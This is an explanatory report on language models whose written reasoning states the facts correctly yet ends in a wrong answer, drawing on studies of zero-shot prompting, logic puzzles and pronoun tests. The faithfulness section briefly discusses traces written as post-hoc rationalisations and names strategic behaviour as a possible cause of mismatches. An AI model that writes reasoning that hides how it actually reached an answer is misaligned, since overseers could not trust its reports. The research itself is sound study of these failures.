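# When a Language Model States the Premises Correctly and Still Reaches the Wrong Answer

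## What it means for written reasoning to contradict itself

A large language model is a neural network that produces text; ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on one. Such a model usually writes out its reasoning before it answers a question that takes several steps. Sometimes it restates the facts of the question correctly and then gives an answer that those facts rule out. Researchers have recorded this on pronoun questions and on well-known puzzles with a condition changed, among other material.

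Suppose a model is told that Anna is taller than Ben and Ben is taller than Carl, and is asked who is the shortest. The answer is Carl. If the model writes "Ben is taller than Carl" and then answers "Ben", the mistake looks odd to a human reader, but less so given how the model writes.

### One token at a time

Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in the textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, describe text generation as a loop. The network takes a stretch of text as input and returns a probability for every token (a word or a piece of a word) that could come next. The software picks either the most probable token or one drawn at random according to the probabilities, adds it to the end of the text, and feeds the longer text back in. The loop stops when the network produces a special token that marks the end of the reply. By the tenth word of a reply, the input is the user's question plus the nine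 words the model has already written, and the next word depends on all of it. Because the loop only adds text, a model cannot delete a false sentence it has written, though it can write a correction afterwards.

In *State over Tokens*, Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025) compare the model to a person in a room with a problem on a whiteboard. The person's memory resets completely every ten seconds, and in each interval the person may read the board and add a single word. Anything the person will need later has to go on the board. But the person can do a good deal of mental arithmetic within one interval and write only the result, and may use private abbreviations that a visitor would misread.

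A prompt is the text that the user supplies. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, distinguished prompts by how many solved examples they contain. A zero-shot prompt gives the question or instruction with no solved examples, while a few-shot prompt gives a few examples first. If those examples include the working, the model tends to write out its own working, and this step-by-step text is called its chain of thought. A trace is the text of one particular chain of thought. A zero-shot prompt can produce the same behaviour by including an instruction to think step by step. One early version of this method used two prompts, the first to request the reasoning and the second to request the answer.

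Reasoning models now write a long trace before they answer, without being told to, because their developers rewarded them during training for right answers to problems that a program can check, such as mathematics. *Self-Speculation for Faster Reasoning Models* (2026) describes how the model produces the trace token by token up to a marker that ends the thinking, and then produces the answer with both the question and the trace as input.

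The answer can therefore come from two sources. In *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, Jia, Benton and Easley (2026) draw two paths by which information from the prompt can reach the answer, either through the trace or directly. The direct path stays open because no part of the software reads the finished trace, works out what follows from it and blocks every other answer. Levy and colleagues point out that the model produces the answer by the same operation that produced the reasoning.

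Suppose a trace ends with "Carl is shorter than both", and the network then gives "Carl" a probability of 97 per cent and "Ben" 2 per cent (the numbers are made up). Random sampling will produce "Ben" one time in fifty. If the wording of the question favours "Ben" strongly enough, "Ben" can even become the most probable name, whatever the trace contains.

Training does not guarantee that a model's answer agrees with its trace either, though it tends to, often strongly. Basic training adjusts the network to give a high probability to the token that came next in a very large body of text. Højer (2025), in *On the Notion that Language Models Reason*, points out that this objective does not enforce logical implications, so a model learns consistency only to the extent that consistency is a pattern in its training text. Højer's broader thesis is that "reasoning" is the wrong word for what these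 models do, but the point about training does not depend on it. Rewards for right answers help only indirectly. If the reward depends on the final answer alone, it strengthens any trace followed by a right answer, even one that contradicts that answer.

### Four ways for the Anna, Ben and Carl question to go wrong

Logic has a vocabulary for locating the fault. A premise is a fact or rule, given in the question or stated in the trace, from which the answer should follow. The conclusion is the statement that should follow from the premises. A step is valid if it could not be false while everything it rests on is true. Validity does not make a conclusion true, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, in its entry *Logical Consequence*, stresses, since one of the premises may be false. A trace without faults looks like this:

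> Anna is taller than Ben. Ben is taller than Carl. So Anna is also taller than Carl, and Carl is shorter than both. Answer: Carl.

**A misread premise.** The model can copy the question wrongly.

> Anna is taller than Ben. Carl is taller than Ben. So Ben is shorter than both. Answer: Ben.

Lee and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces*, would call the sentence about Carl ungrounded because it conflicts with the question. The rest of the reasoning is valid, since Ben would be the shortest if Carl were taller than Ben. The model reached the wrong answer after misstating a premise, which is a different kind of failure from stating the premises correctly and still answering wrongly.

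**An internal contradiction.** Here the correct premise and its opposite stand in the same trace.

> Anna is taller than Ben. Ben is taller than Carl. Since Carl is taller than Ben, Ben is shorter than both. Answer: Ben.

Two of these statements cannot both be true. The model stated the premises correctly before contradicting one of them, so the case counts as "premises stated correctly, answer wrong". A check for validity alone would miss the contradiction. By the standard definition, an argument is valid when no possible situation makes all its premises true and its conclusion false. No situation makes these statements true together, so any answer would pass the check. Contradictions therefore need their own label.

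A clash that the model goes on to repair is harmless:

> Ben is shorter than Anna, so Ben is the shortest. Wait, Ben is taller than Carl. So Carl is the shortest. Answer: Carl.

*Reasoning Consistency Scanning* (Santano, 2026) does not count hedging, or trying several directions before settling on one, as inconsistency. A model cannot erase text it has already generated, so any mistake it corrects stays in the trace. Counting every abandoned sentence as a contradiction would therefore penalise the traces in which the model corrected itself.

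**An invalid or missing step.** The premises can be right and the inference bad.

> Anna is taller than Ben. Ben is taller than Carl. Ben is shorter than Anna, so Ben is the shortest. Answer: Ben.

Ben is shorter than Anna, but that does not make him the shortest of the three. This case counts too. Strictly speaking, it is also a contradiction, because the shortest person cannot be taller than Carl. But when a puzzle's premises settle the answer, every wrong conclusion contradicts them once someone draws the inferences. It is therefore more useful to distinguish contradictions that are visible in the text from those the reader has to derive.

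A missing step can weaken a trace in a similar way. "Anna is taller than Ben, so Carl is the shortest" ends on the right name, but the model has left out the only premise that mentions Carl. Because the answer is right, this is not an example of the failure this report covers, but the same kind of gap can also come before a wrong answer. How much a trace may leave out is partly a matter of taste. Lee and Hockenmaier, who discuss missing steps under coherence, call such judgements subjective. Few readers would object to a trace that went straight from the two premises to "Carl" without stating that Anna is taller than Carl.

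**A reasoning–answer mismatch.** The last example is the plainest.

> Anna is taller than Ben. Ben is taller than Carl. Carl is shorter than both. Answer: Ben.

Every sentence before the answer is true and every step is valid. The trace supports Carl, but the model answers Ben. The term also covers traces that support no answer, where the model gives one anyway. This is the clearest case of "premises stated correctly, answer wrong", because no earlier mistake explains the wrong answer.

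### Correctness, consistency and faithfulness

An answer is correct if it matches the right one. A trace is consistent if its statements agree with its answer, which a reader can judge from the text alone. *Beg to Differ* (Ovalle, Ross and colleagues, 2025) separates the two by removing the final answer from the trace and giving the rest to a reader, who picks the option the reasoning leads to or marks the trace as inconclusive. If the reader's pick differs from the model's answer, the trace does not support that answer. The reader can be a person or another language model, and a language model used this way is called a model judge. An answer can be correct or incorrect, and consistent or inconsistent with its trace, which gives four possible combinations.

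| The model's answer | Does the trace support it? | Example of a trace |
|---|---|---|
| Carl (correct) | Yes | Anna is taller than Ben and Ben is taller than Carl, so Carl is shorter than both. |
| Carl (correct) | No | Anna is taller than Ben, so Ben is the shortest. |
| Ben (incorrect) | Yes | Anna is taller than Ben and Carl is taller than Ben, so Ben is shorter than both. |
| Ben (incorrect) | No | Anna is taller than Ben and Ben is taller than Carl, so Carl is shorter than both. |

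A test that scores only answers cannot distinguish the first two rows. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) give an example of a right answer after a faulty trace, in which a model has to find the perimeter of a right triangle with legs of 5 and 12 centimetres. The model wrongly calculates the third side as 16, then a few lines later adds the correct value, 13, without mentioning the change. Following the written steps would have given a different perimeter.

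The trace with the invalid step ("Ben is shorter than Anna, so Ben is the shortest") is harder to place in the table. A reader who accepts its last line will pick Ben and find the answer supported, while one who redoes the inference will pick Carl and find it unsupported. Santano's definition leans towards the first reading, since it requires only that the answer reflect the conclusions or direction the reasoning established, regardless of factual correctness. Choices like this affect how many traces a study counts as inconsistent.

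Faithfulness concerns how the model reached its answer, which the text does not show. Lee and Hockenmaier note that some authors use the word for logical consistency with the question and the earlier steps, and others for an accurate picture of the model's internal process. It is best to reserve the word for the second meaning, since "consistency" already covers the first. Barez and colleagues call a trace faithful if it identifies the factors that mattered causally and correctly describes how they led to the answer, though it need not mention every internal computation. They list logical soundness as a requirement but not a strict one, because a model can itself reason badly. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) also allows for a trace that is faithful and wrong. If a model really did compare only Anna with Ben, then "Ben is shorter than Anna, so Ben is the shortest"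 is an accurate record of a mistake.

Written reasoning can also agree with the answer without affecting it, which is harder to notice. *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (Wang, Alazali and Zhong, 2026) defines two extremes. In perfect stepwise reasoning, the answer is whatever correctly follows from the written step, even when that step does not fit the question. In perfect skip-step reasoning, the answer is whatever correctly follows from the question, regardless of the written step. Suppose one model of each kind is asked who is the shortest of Anna, Ben and Carl, and both write the same correct reasoning and answer "Carl". If someone then replaces the line "Carl is shorter than both" with "Ben is shorter than both" and lets each model continue from there, the stepwise model answers "Ben", while the skip-step model still answers "Carl".

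The skip-step model's original trace was perfectly consistent but had nothing to do with the answer. When a model writes reasoning to support an answer it has already reached, that reasoning is a post-hoc rationalisation, and its logic can still be flawless. Jia and colleagues conclude that nobody can tell from transcripts alone whether a model used its trace. Finding out requires an intervention test, in which a researcher changes the trace and checks whether the answer changes.

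Levy and colleagues go further and argue that traces are not faithful explanations at all. They compare a trace to the list 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, which a program might write down while computing 42, the next of the Catalan numbers, a sequence that comes up in counting problems. The program needs the earlier values to compute the next one, but the list does not show the formula. The comparison is a good argument that a useful trace can leave out the computation behind it, but it does not show that every trace does. Also, by Barez and colleagues' looser standard, a trace could omit a great deal and still be faithful.

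An inconsistent trace is easier to detect because the fault is visible in the text, but the text does not reveal the cause. In the earlier mismatch, where the trace leads to Carl and the model answers "Ben", something other than the stated reasoning must have led to the answer. It may have been an unlucky random draw, or the wording of the question may have influenced the answer through the direct path. Santano, who sorts inconsistencies into six subtypes, names confusion, post-hoc rationalisation and strategic behaviour as possible causes but does not try to use the transcript to distinguish them. An inconsistency also does not prove that the trace had no influence. Barez and colleagues point out that in the triangle example, the faulty calculation of the third side may still have helped the model reach the correct result.

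## The prompt "Let's think step by step" and its recorded errors

In early 2022, the usual way to get a language model to write out its reasoning was to show it worked examples, which someone had to write for each kind of problem. Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, found that putting "Let's think step by step" after the question, with no examples, had much of the same effect. Their main model, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions, is now many generations old, but the paper is still worth reading for its appendix, which prints dozens of reasoning traces with the answers that followed.

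### Two prompts for one answer

The procedure calls the model twice. The first prompt is the question followed by "Let's think step by step". In one example, Joe throws 25 punches a minute in a fight of five three-minute rounds, and the model wrote that this makes 75 punches a round and 375 in all. The second prompt repeats the first, adds all of the model's reasoning, and ends with the unfinished line "Therefore, the answer (arabic numerals) is". In the boxing example, the model completed it with 375. For multiple-choice questions, the unfinished line is "Therefore, among A through E, the answer is". A program then records the first number or the first capital letter in the reply as the model's answer.

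Kojima and colleagues needed the second prompt because they had thousands of answers to score automatically, and a zero-shot trace can end anywhere and in any form. But it also separates the answer from the reasoning, so the model can give a final answer that doesn't match the reasoning before it.

The model generates the answer afresh with the trace in its context, but the answer may not follow from the trace. The appendix to *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* has an example from PaLM, a large Google model of the time. Wendi has 20 chickens and gives each of them three cups of feed a day. The flock has had 15 cups in the morning and 25 in the afternoon, and the question is how much to give in the last meal. PaLM correctly worked out that the flock needs 60 cups, has had 40 and should get 20 more. It then started an unrelated sentence about the distributive property, and at the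 second prompt it answered 12.

This reasoning–answer mismatch was not caused by random sampling, because the researchers always selected the most probable token. After a trace that had reached 20, the most probable continuation was "12". The stray sentence may have contributed, but it is impossible to tell from the text alone.

A second mismatch probably comes from the wording of the question, which was whether Mickey Mouse is hypothetically *unlikely* to buy something at Zazzle, a website for custom products. The model reasoned that a purchase was unlikely but answered "No" instead of the expected "Yes". "No" would have suited the more ordinary question of whether Mickey would buy something.

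The length limit caused other failures. The researchers cut off each trace from the GPT-3 models after 128 tokens, roughly a hundred words. In one problem, Wendy sold all but three of a box of nine chocolate bars at $3 each, and the model had to find how much she made. It started an algebraic solution with a variable for the number of bars sold, but reached the limit mid-sentence. The researchers then used the second prompt to request an answer that the trace had not reached, and the model gave $12 instead of $18.

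The scoring program added some errors and hid others. When asked what is likely to satisfy someone's curiosity, the model gave a reason for each of the five options and answered "A, B, C, D, or E". The program recorded A, which happened to be correct. An answer that names several options can also be scored as wrong. On a similar question, the model answered "(A) or (D)", and the right option was C.

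### How much the sentence helped

Accuracy rose from 17.7 to 78.7 per cent on MultiArith, a set of 600 school arithmetic problems that take several steps, and from 10.4 to 40.7 per cent on GSM8K, a harder set of school problems. PaLM improved by similar amounts. Accuracy hardly changed on two easier arithmetic sets, most of whose problems need only one step, and it fell from 68.8 to 64.6 per cent on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge.

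Accuracy depended a good deal on the exact wording. Kojima and colleagues tried sixteen openings on MultiArith. "Let's think" alone gave 57.5 per cent, while "Don't think. Just feel." gave 18.8 and "Abrakadabra!" 15.5, both close to the score with no opening. With one of the irrelevant openings, the model made an error but still answered correctly. In that problem, Megan has 16 sweets and eats eight a day. The model wrote, without showing any working, that they would last 2.2 days, then gave the correct answer of 2.

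The wording of the answer line could matter even more. One test describes a coin that starts heads up, says which of four people flip it, and asks whether it is still heads up. When the model had to answer at once, it scored 12.8 per cent with the line "The answer (Yes or No) is" and 53.8 per cent with "The answer is". With reasoning, these scores rose to 91.4 and 87.8 per cent. The gain with the plainer line is still large, but some of the gain with the other line must come from the model giving more answers in the expected form, because 12.8 per cent is far below what guessing would score on a yes-or-no question.

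### Correct results that the model went on to change

To identify the remaining errors, the researchers read and hand-labelled 50 traces with correct answers and 50 with wrong ones from both MultiArith and CommonsenseQA.

"Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners" reports that on MultiArith the model often kept reasoning after it had the answer. In one problem, Adam buys 13 tickets at $9 each and has four left after riding the ferris wheel, and the model has to find how much he spent on the ride. It correctly wrote that Adam used nine tickets and so spent $81 on the ferris wheel. Then it subtracted the $81 from the $117 that all the tickets had cost, and answered 36.

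In another problem, a group of 15 people, eight of them children, eats at a restaurant where adult meals cost $5 and children eat free. The model correctly found that the seven adults would pay $35, then added the eight children and answered 43. In a third trace, from an easier set of problems, the model correctly added the prices of three video games to get $22.58, then subtracted 4 because Melanie already owned four games, a number the solution did not need. School problems seldom contain unneeded numbers, so a model trained on many of them might well learn to use every number it sees, though one example is not enough to establish that.

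The second prompt worked as intended in all three cases, since the answer matches the last figure in the trace. Comparing only the last line with the answer would reveal no error. The conflict is earlier in the trace, between a sentence that answers the question and the conclusion that replaces it.

"One unnecessary step" accounted for 5 of the 50 wrong traces without examples and 1 of the 42 wrong traces when the prompt contained eight solved examples. These numbers are small. The 42 were all the errors the model made with examples, but the 50 were a sample from about 128, which suggests roughly 13 such errors in 600 problems without examples, compared with one with them.

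Some traces restated the premises but did no arithmetic. In one problem, 12 people are queuing for the bumper cars, 10 leave and 15 more join. The model repeated these facts accurately, then concluded that there were 15 people in the queue, when the right number is 17. The labellers put this error under "others", a group that also includes misunderstood questions and traces that hit the length limit. This group made up 10 of the 50 errors without examples in the prompt and 1 of the 42 with them.

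The model sometimes contradicts itself outright on tests that require it to keep track of changes. In one coin problem, it wrote that the coin was heads up after the second person, and then that it "remains tails up" because the third person did not flip it. It then said the fourth person's flip turned the coin back to heads, and answered yes. The coin had been flipped three times, so it was actually tails up. In a problem about dancers who swap partners, the model correctly said that Alice was dancing with Helga after the second swap. The third swap did not involve Alice, so the answer was Helga. But the model also paired Claire with Helga, paired Bob with Sam, and then answered that Alice was dancing with Sam.

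### Sensible reasoning with the wrong answer

The CommonsenseQA errors look different. In one example, the model had to choose where a well-used toy car is likely to be. It reasoned that a toy car is probably in a child's room, that a child's room is probably in a house, and that the car is therefore probably in a house. It chose "house", but the expected answer was "child's room", which the same model had picked when it answered without reasoning.

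The answer follows from the trace, and toy cars are found in houses, so it is hard to call this bad logic. The model did not apply the unwritten convention that the most specific suitable option is the right answer. The labellers classed 31 of the 50 wrong traces as common-sense mistakes and described many of these as logically sound. Such answers are incorrect but consistent with their traces, so they fall outside the failure this report is about.

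Another 14 of the 50 were logical mistakes. One question asks where to go for a grape. The model suggested a fruit stand, then a grocery store, then a vineyard or winery, and finally growing one's own. The options included both "fruit stand" and "winery", but the model answered "food", which is not a place and was not among its suggestions. When it answered this question without reasoning, it too had chosen the correct option, "fruit stand".

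Some correct answers also followed wrong reasoning. The labellers rejected the reasoning for 11 of the 50 correct CommonsenseQA answers, mostly because the model had failed to settle on one option and the scoring program happened to pick the correct letter. On MultiArith, where getting the right number by chance is much less likely, they rejected only 3 of 50.

### Misunderstanding, missing steps and miscalculation

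A year later, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Plan-and-Solve Prompting*, counted errors in a way that is easier to compare across prompts. They tested a slightly newer GPT-3 model on 100 GSM8K problems with "Let's think step by step" and two longer prompts of their own, and sorted each wrong answer into one of three groups. In one of their prompts, they told the model to understand the problem, devise a plan and carry it out. In the other, they also told it to extract the relevant quantities, calculate intermediate results and take care with the arithmetic.

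| Prompt | Miscalculation | Missing step | Misunderstanding | All wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Let's think step by step" | 7 | 12 | 27 | 46 |
| Plan, then solve | 7 | 10 | 26 | 43 |
| Plan with detailed instructions | 5 | 7 | 27 | 39 |

Planning reduced missing-step errors but did not reduce misunderstanding errors, the largest group. *Achieving >97% on GSM8K* (2024) argues that misunderstanding the problem is the main limit on step-by-step reasoning.

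Wang and colleagues use the label "misunderstanding" both for errors in understanding the problem and for errors in the coherence of the reasoning steps. A model that misreads a price and one that reads it correctly but later contradicts itself can both get this label. So the 27 cannot be used as a count of misread premises, and readers cannot work out from the table how many of the 46 traces stated the premises correctly.

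In the same paper, another prompt told the model to extract the variables and their numbers first and then solve the problem step by step, with no mention of a plan. It scored 50.5 per cent on the full GSM8K test, compared with 56.4 for "Let's think step by step" and 59.3 for a prompt that asked for both a plan and the extracted quantities. At least for this model, listing the facts first helped only when the prompt also asked for a plan.

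### A rule that has to run backwards

*Enhancing Zero-Shot Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Large Language Models through Logic* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2023) includes a small logic puzzle in which the missing step is clear, whereas the arithmetic examples leave some doubt about what counts as the missing step. If Tom plays football outside, John joins in. If John plays, Mary does not go outside. Mary is outside. The question is whether Tom is playing.

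The answer is no. The puzzle needs the contrapositive, which turns "if A, then B" into "if not B, then not A". The two always have the same truth value. (The converse, "if B, then A", is a different claim and may be false when the original is true.) The full derivation goes like this:

1. If Tom plays, John plays. (Given.)
2. If John plays, Mary is not outside. (Given.)
3. Mary is outside. (Given.)
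4. If Mary is outside, John is not playing. (Contrapositive of line 2.)
5. John is not playing. (From lines 3 and 4.)
6. If John is not playing, Tom is not playing. (Contrapositive of line 1.)
7. Tom is not playing. (From lines 5 and 6.)

Strictly, the first rule covers only football outside, so line 7 does not rule out that Tom is playing indoors. ChatGPT did not raise that point. Zhao and colleagues report that in nine out of ten attempts, it concluded that nobody could tell whether Tom was playing.

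In the only full transcript in the paper, ChatGPT restated all three premises correctly and got as far as line 5, so it had already applied one rule backwards without help. It then wrote, correctly, that John's not playing does not mean that Tom *is* playing, but this rules out only the answer "yes". It did not check whether the same fact meant that Tom was not playing, and it concluded that the information was insufficient. When the user told it to "use contraposition to deduce", it wrote out both contrapositives and reached the right answer. It could evidently carry out the step but had failed to identify that it was needed.

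We can also reach the answer without running a rule backwards. Suppose Tom is playing. Then John is playing, so Mary is not outside. But Mary is outside, so Tom is not playing. Logicians call this method reductio ad absurdum, which proves a claim by assuming its opposite and deriving a contradiction.

Zhao and colleagues built an automatic check on this principle. Write P for the facts in the question, T₁ to Tᵢ₋₁ for the steps accepted so far, and Tᵢ for the step under examination. The step follows from what came before if

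P ∧ T₁ ∧ … ∧ Tᵢ₋₁ ∧ ¬Tᵢ

is a contradiction, where ∧ means "and" and ¬ means "not". This is the usual definition of a valid step, written in symbols.

The language model evaluates this formula in prose, without a logic program. Since models are poor at finding mistakes in their own text, the researchers turned the task into a choice. The model writes two short reviews, opening one with the claim that the step is true and the other with the claim that it is false. It then compares them and adopts the more plausible one. If it decides the step is false, it rewrites the step, discards everything after it and continues from the new version.

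In one clear example, the model stated a premise correctly and then ignored it. In the problem, today is 10 April 1985, Jane has an appointment in three days, and the question asks for the date ten days ago. The model wrote down today's date correctly and worked out that the appointment was on 13 April, but then subtracted the ten days from the appointment date, which gave 3 April. The check caught the mistake and produced 31 March, but it flagged the sixth step, although the error began in the fourth, where the model chose to count back from 13 April. The check had passed both the fourth and fifth steps.

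The gains were small. With GPT-4, accuracy rose from 94.3 to 95.7 per cent on GSM8K and from 71.6 to 74.3 per cent on AQuA, a set of harder algebra questions. GPT-3.5 gained 1.4 and 3.5 points on the same tests. It lost 2.5 points on a test about people who swap objects, where the check made 6.6 per cent of the correct answers wrong and corrected only 3.8 per cent of the wrong ones.

In one published example, a check turned a correct answer into a wrong one. In the problem, Mike scores four points in the first half of a table tennis session and 25 per cent more in the second half. The model correctly calculated five points for the second half and nine in total. The review containing arguments against this calculation gave another way to work out the same five points but treated the result as the total, which led the model to change its answer from nine to five.

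Even so, the contest between two reviews did better than simply telling the model to double-check each step. That instruction lowered GPT-3.5's GSM8K score from 78.8 to 76.2 per cent, while the full method raised it to 80.2. A model that has to argue that a step is false will look harder for a fault, which helps it catch real errors but also explains some of the damage when the step is correct.

### Valid steps that lead nowhere

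ChatGPT's remark that John's absence does not put Tom on the pitch was true but did not help solve the puzzle. Saparov and He (2022) found in *Language Models Are Greedy Reasoners* that steps of roughly this kind were the main source of error in a much larger and more controlled set of puzzles.

The researchers built a test called PrOntoQA, using a computer to generate puzzles from small hierarchies of concepts. A typical puzzle includes the statements that Fae is a cat, that cats are carnivores, and that carnivores are mammals and are not herbivorous. The model has to decide whether it is true that Fae is not herbivorous. Most versions replaced the real concepts with invented ones such as "wumpus", so that the model could not answer from general knowledge. Because the sentences follow a simple grammar, a program could translate every line of the model's reasoning back into logic and check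 it.

The program checked separately whether each step followed from earlier lines and whether it belonged to the proof. Saparov and He call a step misleading if it follows from earlier lines but doesn't belong to the proof, as with "Fae is a carnivore, carnivores are mammals, so Fae is a mammal."

In the five-step puzzles with invented concepts, 93.2 per cent of the model's steps were strictly valid and 5.9 per cent were invalid. When a proof failed, it first left the correct path far more often through a valid but misleading step than through an invalid one. The model chose these misleading steps where several valid steps were available, and the longer it stayed off the correct path, the less likely it was to return. Accuracy fell to the level of guessing in the hardest arrangement, which had five steps and listed the facts in the reverse of the order needed.

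This pattern may carry over to zero-shot prompts, since some of the errors above fit it. In the ferris wheel problem, for example, the subtraction of 81 from 117 is correct but unnecessary. However, every prompt in the PrOntoQA experiments contained eight solved puzzles of the same type, which may be why so few steps were invalid. The puzzles also require only one rule of inference, the one that derives "Fae is a carnivore" from "all cats are carnivores" and "Fae is a cat". None of them needs a contrapositive, so a model could do well on them and still get stuck on the problem about Tom, John and Mary.

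### What solved examples add

A solved example invites a model to reason and also shows it what the working should look like. In the best-known example from the period, Roger has five tennis balls and buys two cans of three. The solution does the sum in a couple of short sentences and ends with "The answer is 11." Eight solutions like this give a model a pattern for how long the working should be, what sort of operations to expect, when to stop and how to state the result. The model can then put the answer at the end of its own trace, so no second prompt is needed to extract it.

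The prompt "Let's think step by step" gives the model no examples, and this changes the errors it makes on MultiArith. Without examples, the model more often failed to start, failed to stop or ran out of space. With examples, a larger share of its errors were slips in calculation (11 of 42, against 4 of 50 without examples), and it tended to fail when it put several operations into one expression, such as (3 + 2) × 4. Kojima and colleagues measured accuracy of 78.7 per cent without examples, 84.8 with two and 93.0 with eight.

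The format of the examples seems to matter more than their subject. When Kojima and colleagues used solved CommonsenseQA questions as examples for AQuA, which is also multiple-choice, accuracy was 31.9 per cent, not far below the 33.5 per cent for the zero-shot prompt. When they used the same examples for MultiArith, where the answer is a number, accuracy dropped to 27.0 per cent, and the model would have done far better with no examples. They take this as evidence that models mostly learn the format from examples. Later researchers used pronoun questions to measure whether examples also reduce contradictions.

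### Zero-shot reasoning since 2025

By the middle of the decade, examples gave less of an advantage. Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *To CoT or Not to CoT?*, tested 14 models on 20 sets of questions and found that examples made little difference to which tests benefited from step-by-step reasoning. They also compared four common zero-shot instructions on one small model and found only slight differences, whereas the results for "Let's think" and "Let's think step by step" had once differed by 21 points. School arithmetic had become easy for the better models. Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, solved 96.1 per cent of GSM8K with examples, compared with 48.7 per cent for GPT-3 in 2022.

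What persisted was the pattern by type of question. These are the average accuracies, in per cent, across the 14 models, all without examples:

| Type of question | Immediate answer | Step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 22.6 | 50.2 |
| Symbols and formal logic | 45.2 | 56.1 |
| Factual knowledge | 73.3 | 77.5 |
| Reasoning over ordinary text | 58.3 | 60.3 |
| Common sense | 74.8 | 75.7 |

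Even the gain on factual knowledge comes mostly from mathematics. On MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam covering many school and university subjects, up to 95 per cent of the improvement came from questions with an equals sign in the question or in the model's output.

All 14 models date from 2024 or earlier, and none is a reasoning model as this report uses the term. The figures therefore show how an instruction to reason can affect a model that would otherwise answer at once. The reasoning models of 2026 write a trace unprompted and normally without examples, so zero-shot reasoning is now usual and the instruction has largely lost its purpose. Sprague and colleagues had called for models with more training in reasoning.

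They also asked which part of the work the written steps improve. For problems in mathematics and formal logic, they separated planning, which puts the question into precise terms, from execution, which derives the answer. The model wrote the plan as a Python program or a set of logical formulas. It then gave the answer immediately, worked through the plan in writing, or passed the plan to a Python interpreter for mathematics or the theorem prover Z3 for logic. Working through the plan in writing usually beat an immediate answer, so most of the benefit lay in the execution. Using the interpreter or prover beat both in most settings.

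For the puzzle about Tom, the plan would consist of three formulas: Tom implies John, John implies not Mary, and Mary. A theorem prover can add "Tom is playing", find that the four statements cannot all be true, and report that Tom is not playing. This is the procedure that Zhao and colleagues had the language model imitate in prose, but the prover cannot skip the second contrapositive or abandon a correct result. It still depends on the language model for the formulas. If the model writes "John implies Tom" for the first rule, the prover will correctly report that the premises do not determine whether Tom is playing.

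## Pronoun questions where the reasoning names one person and the answer another

*Self-Contradictory Reasoning Evaluation and Detection* (Liu, Sanyal and colleagues, 2024) tests a language model on the sentence "The cleaner got mad at the farmer because she brought lots of dirt." Most readers take "she" to be the farmer, since people get angry with whoever made the mess. The model first restated the sentence with the pronoun replaced, writing that the cleaner was angry because "the farmer brought lots of dirt". It then noted that the cleaner got mad, and concluded that "she" was the cleaner.

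The model's output contradicts itself. In the first line the farmer brings the dirt, which settles the question, but in the last line the cleaner does. The cleaner did get mad, but that has no bearing on who brought the dirt.

The sentence comes from WinoBias, a test of whether gender stereotypes affect how models interpret pronouns. Each sentence mentions one mostly male occupation and one mostly female occupation, based on US labour statistics, and has two versions that differ in the pronoun. Here "she" refers to the farmer, which goes against the stereotype, and the model wrongly gave the stereotypical answer.

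### What counts as self-contradictory

Liu and colleagues identify three types of self-contradictory reasoning. They set rᵢ to 1 if step i of the reasoning is correct and 0 if not, and a to 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if not.

| Type | Condition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Correct reasoning, wrong answer | rᵢ = 1 for every i, and a = 0 | A guard is a fan of a writer "because he was the best at writing romantic novels". The model explains that the guard enjoys the writer's novels, then answers that "he" is the guard. |
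| 2. Wrong reasoning, correct answer | rᵢ = 0 for some i, and a = 1 | An analyst runs into an attendant "who kept raising his voice". The model reasons that "his" indicates a man and therefore means the attendant. |
| 3. Contradictory reasoning | rᵢ contradicts rⱼ for some i ≠ j | The cleaner and the farmer. |

The guard example is a reasoning–answer mismatch. In the attendant example, the reasoning and the answer both name the attendant, so they don't contradict each other. The reasoning is still poor, because the sentence doesn't give the gender of either person. The "self-contradiction rate" that Liu and colleagues report therefore includes every right answer with a fault in its reasoning, even when there is no contradiction.

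The rate also excludes wrong answers after wrong reasoning unless two of the steps contradict each other, so a model that got every question wrong through bad but consistent reasoning would score zero.

Whether a case belongs to the first or the third type can depend on whether the conclusion counts as part of the reasoning. The formal definition includes it, but the researchers tell the judging model to leave the answer out when it assesses the reasoning in one of their prompts for detecting these errors automatically. Without the conclusion in its last line, the trace about the cleaner contains only true statements, and the case becomes correct reasoning with a wrong answer.

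### What six solved examples changed

The researchers chose short questions that people find easy. Besides WinoBias, they used WinoGender, which also tests for gender bias, and WinoGrande, which tests common sense with sentences that have a blank and two options for filling it. From WinoBias they took only sentences where a reader cannot tell from grammar alone who the pronoun refers to.

They tested GPT-3.5, Mistral 7B (a small open model) and Claude 3 Opus (a larger model Anthropic released in 2024). Each model answered 50 questions from each set under four prompts, which gave 1,800 answers to label. Two prompts contained six solved examples with reasoning written by people, and the other two contained none. Within each pair, one prompt asked for the answer first and the other asked for the reasoning first. The models always picked the most probable token, so the errors were not caused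 by random sampling.

These are the self-contradiction rates in per cent. Each cell gives the answer-first rate before the slash and the reasoning-first rate after it.

| Model and prompt | WinoBias | WinoGender | WinoGrande |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, no examples | 28 / 34 | 60 / 40 | 30 / 16 |
| GPT-3.5, six examples | 32 / 38 | 26 / 22 | 18 / 20 |
| Mistral 7B, no examples | 48 / 46 | 42 / 26 | 24 / 30 |
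| Mistral 7B, six examples | 50 / 44 | 26 / 32 | 26 / 30 |
| Claude 3 Opus, no examples | 10 / 64 | 12 / 20 | 6 / 6 |
| Claude 3 Opus, six examples | 10 / 8 | 2 / 6 | 4 / 4 |

When GPT-3.5 gave its answer before its reasoning, examples cut the share of traces that the labellers rejected as self-contradictory from 60 to 26 per cent on WinoGender, or from 30 questions to 13. On WinoBias the share rose from 28 to 32 per cent, a difference of two questions that could easily be chance, even though the same examples raised accuracy from 56 to 72 per cent.

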